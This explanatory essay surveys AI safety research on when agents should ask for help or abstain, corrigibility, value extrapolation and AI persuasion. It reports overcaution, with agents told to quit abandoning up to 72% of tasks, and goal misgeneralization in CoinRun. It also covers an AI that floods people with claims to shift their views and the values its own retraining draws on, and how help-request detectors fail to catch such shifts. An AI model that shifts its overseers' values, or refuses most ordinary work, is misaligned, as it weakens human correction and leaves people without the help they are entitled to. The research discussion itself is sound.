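Without help or some further assumption, an agent choosing between two doors, one leading permanently to heaven and the other permanently to hell, can only guess. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces help from a mentor with a safe default. In each round, the agent either follows a policy it learned in training, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, or abstains and gets 0. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had followed the policy.

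They measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from one fully familiar point, where the policy is known to do good. They also assume that results can't worsen suddenly as this distance grows. Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar point with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. The radius is about 7 for a thousand rounds and 14 for a million. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and uses the policy in each cell until it has enough evidence that the policy does harm there. Outside the region it always abstains. If the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss compared with the best possible choices tends to zero as T grows.

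The same paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar. The old policy might work everywhere, or it might get worse as situations become less familiar. An agent that always abstains never finds out which, and one that tries the policy even once risks a loss as large as everything it could have gained. Liaw and Plaut also note that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because any single loss averages out over a long enough period. The model therefore does not capture errors such as human extinction, where the loss would not average out.

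### Can present systems tell when to ask?

Results from CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin, are discouraging for simple agents. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from an expert trained with coins in random places. The agent asked when it was uncertain about its next move, and they tried five measures of that uncertainty. Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and rarely when it met the coin. Asking when a detector flagged unusual observations worked better, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

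To find out why, the researchers trained two programs directly on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The program given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal representation of the screen asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the internal representation did not include the coin at all. A detector that relies on that representation therefore could not have detected that the coin had moved.

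In a follow-up, once the agent asked for help, the expert kept control for the rest of the level. The more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better in CoinRun than choosing levels at random. A simple rule, asking at each step with a fixed probability, beat them both there and in a maze game. If that probability is 2%, the agent has an 18% chance of asking within 10 steps and an 87% chance within 100, so an agent that is stuck will probably get help. One of the uncertainty measures also did well in CoinRun, but Plaut describes all the results as moderate at best.

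He also points out that the time-based rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, asking for help after a long delay would be useless. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes a language-model agent with a similar rule. The agent counts a sub-task as failed when it takes too many steps, and asks an expert after more than three failures in a row. This suits work where failure is easy to see and does little harm. The rule might not catch an AI that wrongly registered two million voters, because the AI could finish every application on time.

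Training can improve an AI's judgement about when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for well-chosen questions asked better questions in new tasks and completed more of the tasks. Training on database queries alone also improved its questions in software engineering, and training on software engineering alone improved its questions about databases. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) found that robots on exploration tasks did better with a learned policy for requesting help than with fixed thresholds, and that the learned policy reduced their supervisors' workload. The transfer between databases and software engineering is encouraging, but both fields are technical, and someone can usually supply a missing detail about a database. An AI that asks for help with a new moral question will not always find someone who can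 answer it.

An agent that has nobody to ask for help can quit the task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, health records and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to give a named delivery worker access to a house without saying which person of that name they meant. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

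Telling agents that they could quit raised average safety by 0.17. Telling them that they *must* quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information raised it by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03. The effects varied widely between models, as these results for the stricter instruction show.

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
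|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0% |

This is a useful gain from a few sentences of text, and it shows that some models could recognise many of the risks but had carried on regardless. Helpfulness fell only slightly, but most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for it to begin with, so they had little to lose by quitting. The simulator also made the tasks especially risky, and an agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be nearly useless. Plaut adds that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be safe.

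### Caution in a transformed society

The strict instruction to quit would apply to almost everything if people had little experience of the consequences. In the earlier invented example of fast change with yearly retraining, about 72% of decisions were unfamiliar by the end of the year. An AI that asked about all of them, or abstained from them, would save people little work. The AI could ask or abstain less often by considering the stakes as well as the unfamiliarity. For example, it can safely experiment with an unfamiliar coffee machine if the worst result is bad coffee.

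A cautious AI also needs a safe default, and doing nothing is often unsafe. If the AI that manages the electoral register leaves two million applications unanswered until after polling day, the effect is the same as refusing them. Plaut allows for fallback policies other than inaction, but the evidence that a fallback is safe comes from before the shift. For the AI that schedules grid repairs, the old night-time schedule would be a dangerous fallback. People can prepare better defaults in advance, such as a law that postpones an election when many votes are in dispute.

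There may also be too few people to answer the AIs' questions. Suppose a million AIs each make 1,000 decisions a day and ask about 10% of them. That is 100 million questions a day, which would take a million people to answer if each can handle 100. As the queue grows, so does *k*. If *k* rises twentyfold while *c* stays the same, the confidence at which an AI should act without asking falls from 99.9% to 98%, so it accepts twenty times the risk. Given the delay, this is the right choice for each question, but the risks add up across millions of decisions. There may be far fewer distinct questions, since two million applications from copies raise the same issue and one answer could serve every AI that meets it. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy AI in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to deploy it without any.

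An AI won't ask for help if it doesn't notice that a situation is unfamiliar. In Spizzirri's example of consent, approvals that users give out of excessive trust look the same as earlier ones, so a detector that compares inputs finds nothing unusual. If the assistant never needed to distinguish careful from automatic approval in training, its internal state may not represent the difference, just as the CoinRun agent's did not represent the coin. A time-based rule doesn't help either, because the assistant completes all its tasks.

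The random questions in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues offer some protection, because the agent asks them no matter how confident it is. If assistants handled a million approvals a day and sent one in a thousand for review, people would see 1,000 a day. In the algorithm, the share of random questions is smaller for longer runs, which is reasonable when the mentor's policy never changes. In a changing society, developers would have to keep that share up indefinitely, and reviewers would have to notice that "yes" no longer meant what it used to.

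## Correcting an AI's values over time, and the limits of human judgement

When an AI asks people for help, they answer with their current views, which may differ from those they held when it was trained. Many researchers therefore argue that an AI shouldn't carry fixed values into a transformed society. They think it should be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and that developers should update it as people work out what they think about new situations.

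Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential argument for this, which Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, quotes in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of what people want, it will pass the distortion on, and each new generation may add to it. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want its understanding to improve. Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts close enough to being corrigible will become more so. If he is right, developers don't have to get human values exactly right at the start.

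### Three things an AI could follow

The argument leaves open what counts as the overseer's preferences. Suppose an AI plans meals for a city's schools and hospitals. Meat grown without animals becomes cheap, and people begin to think differently about killing animals for food.

| What the AI follows | What goes in | Who decides | What happens to the menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current instructions | Orders from the people in charge | Whoever has the authority to give orders | The AI serves ordinary meat until an official tells it to stop |
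| Regular retraining | New judgements, collected at intervals | Raters, and the developers who choose them and write the questions | The menus change after a round in which most raters object to ordinary meat |
| What people would want after longer reflection | A model of people's minds and rules for extending their wishes | Programmers, who choose the rules, and then the AI's prediction | The menus may change now, if the AI predicts that people will come to regret the killing |

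Following instructions is the easiest of these to check, because nobody has to predict anyone's views. But people give instructions without knowing everything the AI knows. In an example by Yudkowsky, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gives him box A has obeyed him but hasn't helped him. An obedient AI also takes on the morals of whoever controls it, so it would serve a dictator as readily as an elected council.

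Retraining can draw on far more people and pick up changes that no official has ordered. But it always lags behind events, and raters may keep using words that have come to mean more than one thing. Raters also have to understand what they are rating, which gets harder as AI does more complex work.

### Retraining an AI whose work people can't judge

People could supervise a weak AI, which would supervise a stronger one, and so on. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) objects that people drop out of this chain once the AIs pass human ability, so later changes in human values never reach the strongest system. The paper sketches an alternative in which one model, about as capable as a human, stands in for people and a second, more capable model does the planning.

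1. People regularly retrain the stand-in on tasks that they can judge, so that it keeps up with their values.
2. The planner splits a hard task into subtasks that the stand-in can manage.
3. The stand-in solves each subtask and scores the solution.
4. The planner combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the planner on the correctness score plus the sum of the stand-in's scores.

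If people changed their minds about meat, developers would update the stand-in, and its new scores would gradually change the planner.

All this depends on what Mai and colleagues call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis, which holds that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned with human values, the whole will be too. Their example shows how it could fail. An AI has to book a restaurant that suits a group, using three harmless subtasks: ask someone which restaurants they like, find one that everyone likes, and book a table. A good planner asks everybody, finds the overlap and makes one booking. A bad planner books every restaurant each person likes before looking for the overlap, which means 18 bookings if six people name three restaurants each.

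Both planners use the same three subtasks, so the stand-in could score them equally well. If the checking program checks only that the group has a table somewhere everyone likes, both also pass the correctness check. The training signal then doesn't favor making one booking over making 18.

Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how the planner may combine solutions. For example, a ban on putting one loop inside another would have prevented the extra bookings. They would also keep subtasks about as hard as a person can handle, because very simple subtasks leave the difficult decisions to the step that combines their solutions. They also suggest that the stand-in could judge a summary of the whole plan. They hope the planner will learn the intention behind the scores, as strong models partly do when weaker models train them. But they ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that their framework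 doesn't directly ensure that the planner's internal goals are good.

The hypothesis matters more when actions that are harmless individually cause harm together. Registering one eligible voter is good, but registering two million copies of one person gives that person control of the city. Scoring each registration separately would not reveal the difference. The framework also does not examine why people's values have changed, so the stand-in learns their new judgements whether they came from experience or from manipulation.

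### What people would want after longer reflection

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. He calls what someone would want under these conditions their "volition", and "coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's volitions agree strongly enough.

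The AI would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would change. In Fred's case, it only has to account for one fact he doesn't know. Harder questions require longer predictions, and Yudkowsky describes three ways these predictions become less trustworthy.

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the extended wish is.
- **Muddle** is how much it contradicts itself. For example, someone might not want a banana if they got one but complain if they didn't.
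- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

All three should limit what the AI does, especially when it steers people toward an outcome rather than preventing one. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons no one today can understand, the AI shouldn't fill present lives with cheesecake, though it might stop people from destroying all of it. When the answer depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should keep the options open. If an early version finds people's wishes too chaotic to predict, it should wait, call a programmer or shut down.

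The result isn't a majority vote. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%.

This process would suit new situations well if anyone could build it, because it is meant to find judgements that people haven't made yet. But the programmers would choose its starting rules. Yudkowsky wanted them to have no more say than anyone else, and he hoped the process would correct those rules. He granted that different starting rules might lead to different final ones.

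In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of themselves would value. He identifies three problems with it. The first is circularity, because deciding which changes make someone a better judge already requires values. The second is indeterminacy, because someone might reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order, and the theory may not determine which conclusion counts. The third is passivity, because people who treat their values as something a process will reveal may neglect their own part in choosing who to become.

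People also disagree about whose wishes to include. Carlsmith notes a drift in thinking about AI risk towards distrusting even other humans to reshape the universe according to values they would hold on reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, reports a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of combining wishes. Suppose that people's representatives bargain, and that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. The expected value of a failed negotiation for the rest is then about

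0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the malicious 1% could demand nearly everything in return for not carrying out their threat. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point. He added that people who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, aren't smart enough to implement the proposal.

Arbital advises against giving a first superintelligent system the goal of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. It recommends an AI with limited tasks instead. Today's nearest equivalent to extrapolated volition is to ask a language model what people would think after careful reflection, but most of the people whose text the model learned from haven't done that reflection.

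### People face distribution shift too

Instructions, ratings and models of people's minds all depend on human judgement. In 2018, Dai argued that human judgement might share a weakness with machine learning systems, which often fail on unfamiliar inputs. He saw no reason to expect human values to be different, since they also took shape under particular conditions. He suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it.

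Even a well-meaning AI could push people out of that region in several ways.

- It could give them so much power, or put them in such novel situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give practically random answers.
- It could offer options that some part of human motivation finds irresistible, like far stronger versions of addictive video games and social media.
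- While looking for what people want most, it could in effect search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that reliably produce a wrong judgement.
- It could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because people had asked for its honest help with an ethical question.

Corrigibility offers little protection in these cases because the AI doesn't have to deceive or disobey anyone. Dai recognised that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI, but he expected AI to make them worse by speeding up technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.

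Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AIs, some will have bad goals and others will serve owners who gain by changing what other people value. He thought attack would be easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target now holds the desired belief, which gives an AI a clear measure to optimize. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody has a good measure for that. Cutting people off from outside contact would protect them, but it would also stunt their moral development.

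Another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. This is a good reason to doubt that human judgement fails as soon as conditions change. Dai answered that friendly people with plenty of time might eventually reach correct conclusions, but that cults and Nazism show that ordinary human persuaders can overcome people's explicit reasoning.

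Christiano suggested that an AI could answer to an idealized version of people, or to people in a safe environment. This raises the difficulties of extrapolated volition again, though giving people a quiet room and a month to think would be easier than creating idealized versions of them.

A more philosophical objection was that a person's values can't be mistaken if they are the standard of what is right for that person. However, people often come to see their own past judgements as mistakes, especially those made while misinformed, addicted or under pressure. That is enough to make sense of corrupted judgement in clear cases, but it doesn't settle the unclear ones.

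### How strongly AI can move human judgement

When Dai raised these worries, he had little direct evidence about AI's influence on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since measured it in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who argued for that position. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

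Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the ten positions.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
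| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

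Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This weakens the argument that people will notice a problem if the reasoning is explicit, at least in quick conversations on unfamiliar subjects.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and conversations with professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

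Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

These experiments are more relevant to deliberate manipulation than to an AI that changes people's values by accident, because the researchers told the AI to persuade. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with a stranger, and their deeper values may be harder to change. Some may also have changed their minds because they learned something true, not because their judgement was corrupted. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

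Because the effect fades, a developer collecting ratings for retraining would record a shift of about 13 points straight after conversations like these, but about 2 points several months later. Waiting is therefore a simple protection against a single persuasive conversation, though it makes the training data older. It would help much less if people talked to an assistant every day, because they would never go months without one. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

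### Whether errors shrink or grow

In his 2022 post, Dai responded to Christiano's argument by questioning the overseer's values. A system made up of a human and a corrigible AI may have distorted values because the human does. The human may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs, or reward others for moral certainty. They may also be careless about new experiences, changes to their own minds, or messages that an AI has optimized for persuasion. Christiano's argument gives a reason to think that the AI will move towards the overseer, but not that the overseer will move towards better values.

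A simple model shows what is at stake. Let e(t) be the distance, after *t* rounds of retraining, between the values an AI acts on and those people would endorse after careful, undistorted thought. In each round, criticism and experience remove a share *c* of the error. But the AI also influences the people whose judgements will retrain it, which adds a share *m*. Then

e(t+1) = (1 − c + m) × e(t)

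The error shrinks if *c* is greater than *m* and grows if *m* is greater. If the error starts at 10 and *c* is 0.3, then after ten rounds the error is about 1.1 when *m* is 0.1, but about 26 when *m* is 0.4. The AI accepts every correction in both cases, so the model shows why willingness to be corrected isn't enough, although the numbers are invented and nobody knows how to measure *e*.

A single number also hides differences between values. One reader of Dai's post guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, so that some errors would correct themselves while others grew. The reader hoped for an AI that works out values roughly as careful people do, using its best current idea of what counts as a mistake to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. General principles of reasoning may be easier to get right than particular moral questions, and the principles can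 help to correct one another. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on how to reason about such questions in relation to AI, and he called that a generous overestimate.

His question also affects the case for corrigibility. If people's values correct themselves from a wide range of starting points, teaching an AI those values directly might also work, even with some errors. If they don't, an AI that faithfully follows its overseer may lead to terrible outcomes. The argument for a broad basin therefore favours corrigibility over teaching values directly only if the basin is broad for corrigibility and narrow for values, and even then the overseer's own errors remain a problem.

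### Frozen values and manipulated ones

Developers could escape this feedback by freezing an AI's values now, but that would also freeze the developers' own moral errors. A powerful AI might then keep enforcing those errors long after people had learned better, a danger known as lock-in. A hypothetical example on Arbital has the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky noted that racially segregated buses were still within living memory, and asked which normal practices of his own time would horrify later generations.

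An AI whose values stay open to correction can still help make its overseer's bad values permanent. One reader suggested that Christiano's approach is valuable mainly because it prevents wrong preferences from becoming permanent. Dai replied that this could still happen if the overseer had bad preferences about how their own values should change. For instance, a ruler who dislikes criticism might have a corrigible AI filter it out for the rest of his life. Dai thought teaching an AI values directly could be safer in some cases, because people could inspect what it had learned about how they want their values to change and might notice the danger.

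Following people's values wherever they lead is no better. Arbital points out that an AI can't look up what civilization will believe in a thousand years and adopt that, because its own actions will affect those beliefs. Even if it did nothing, people might by then have damaged their minds while trying to make themselves happier. So an AI needs a way to tell which changes to follow. Four tests seem the most promising, and the last two come from a reader of Dai's post.

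- **Reasons.** The change came from learning facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better.
- **Explanation.** People as they were before would accept the change if someone explained it to them.
- **A better judge.** Someone who reasons a little better than people did before or after the change, and who knows everything that both knew, would consistently side with the later view.
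- **Intact abilities.** The changed people could still survive and rebuild a civilization without the technology that changed them. People who spend their lives stimulating their brains' pleasure centres would fail this test.

Suppose a city has an AI adviser that publishes reports before referendums. Over ten years, support for letting the adviser decide such questions alone rises from 20% to 75%. Its forecasts have been good, and citizens remember some expensive mistakes of their own. They also talk every day to personal assistants, many of which run on the same model as the adviser. Should the adviser's developers treat the new majority as a considered judgement?

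The change seems to pass the test of reasons, because citizens have learned facts and heard arguments. But the persuasion experiments suggest that a fast stream of claims can move people whether the claims are true or not. Developers could compare volunteers whose assistants argue for one side, argue for the other, or don't discuss the question. This would help show whether the same assistants could have produced a majority for keeping referendums if told to. If support also rose among people whose assistants hadn't discussed the question, the city would have better evidence that experience had changed their minds.

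The test of explanation is less useful here. Some citizens who opposed the idea ten years ago would probably accept it after seeing the adviser's record, and others wouldn't. Real moral progress often fails this test too, since many opponents of votes for women heard the arguments and remained opposed. Yudkowsky allows for changes that people would accept only after a long education, but in this city the assistants would provide much of that education.

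No one can consult the better judge directly. An AI could predict that judge's verdict, but the city would then be relying on an AI's prediction to decide whether AI can be trusted.

The city could test whether citizens' abilities are intact by switching off the adviser and the assistants for three months and seeing whether they can still run a budget debate and understand the case for a flood barrier. If they can't, their belief that the adviser decides better is probably less reliable, because they have lost the skill needed to check it. This wouldn't prove them wrong, since people can depend on others for something, as most do for food, without being corrupted by it.

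The tests would detect an assistant that lied to everyone or drugged them, but they don't settle this more ordinary case. Yudkowsky's preference for keeping options open suggests a compromise. The city could let the adviser decide for four years, after which the adviser's powers would lapse unless citizens renewed them in a referendum held after a period without assistants. Citizens would have to accept some bad decisions or delays, but they would be able to change their minds.

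The adviser would still have to leave irreversible decisions, such as changing who can vote, to citizens. People today would have to list those decisions before knowing what the new technologies could do.
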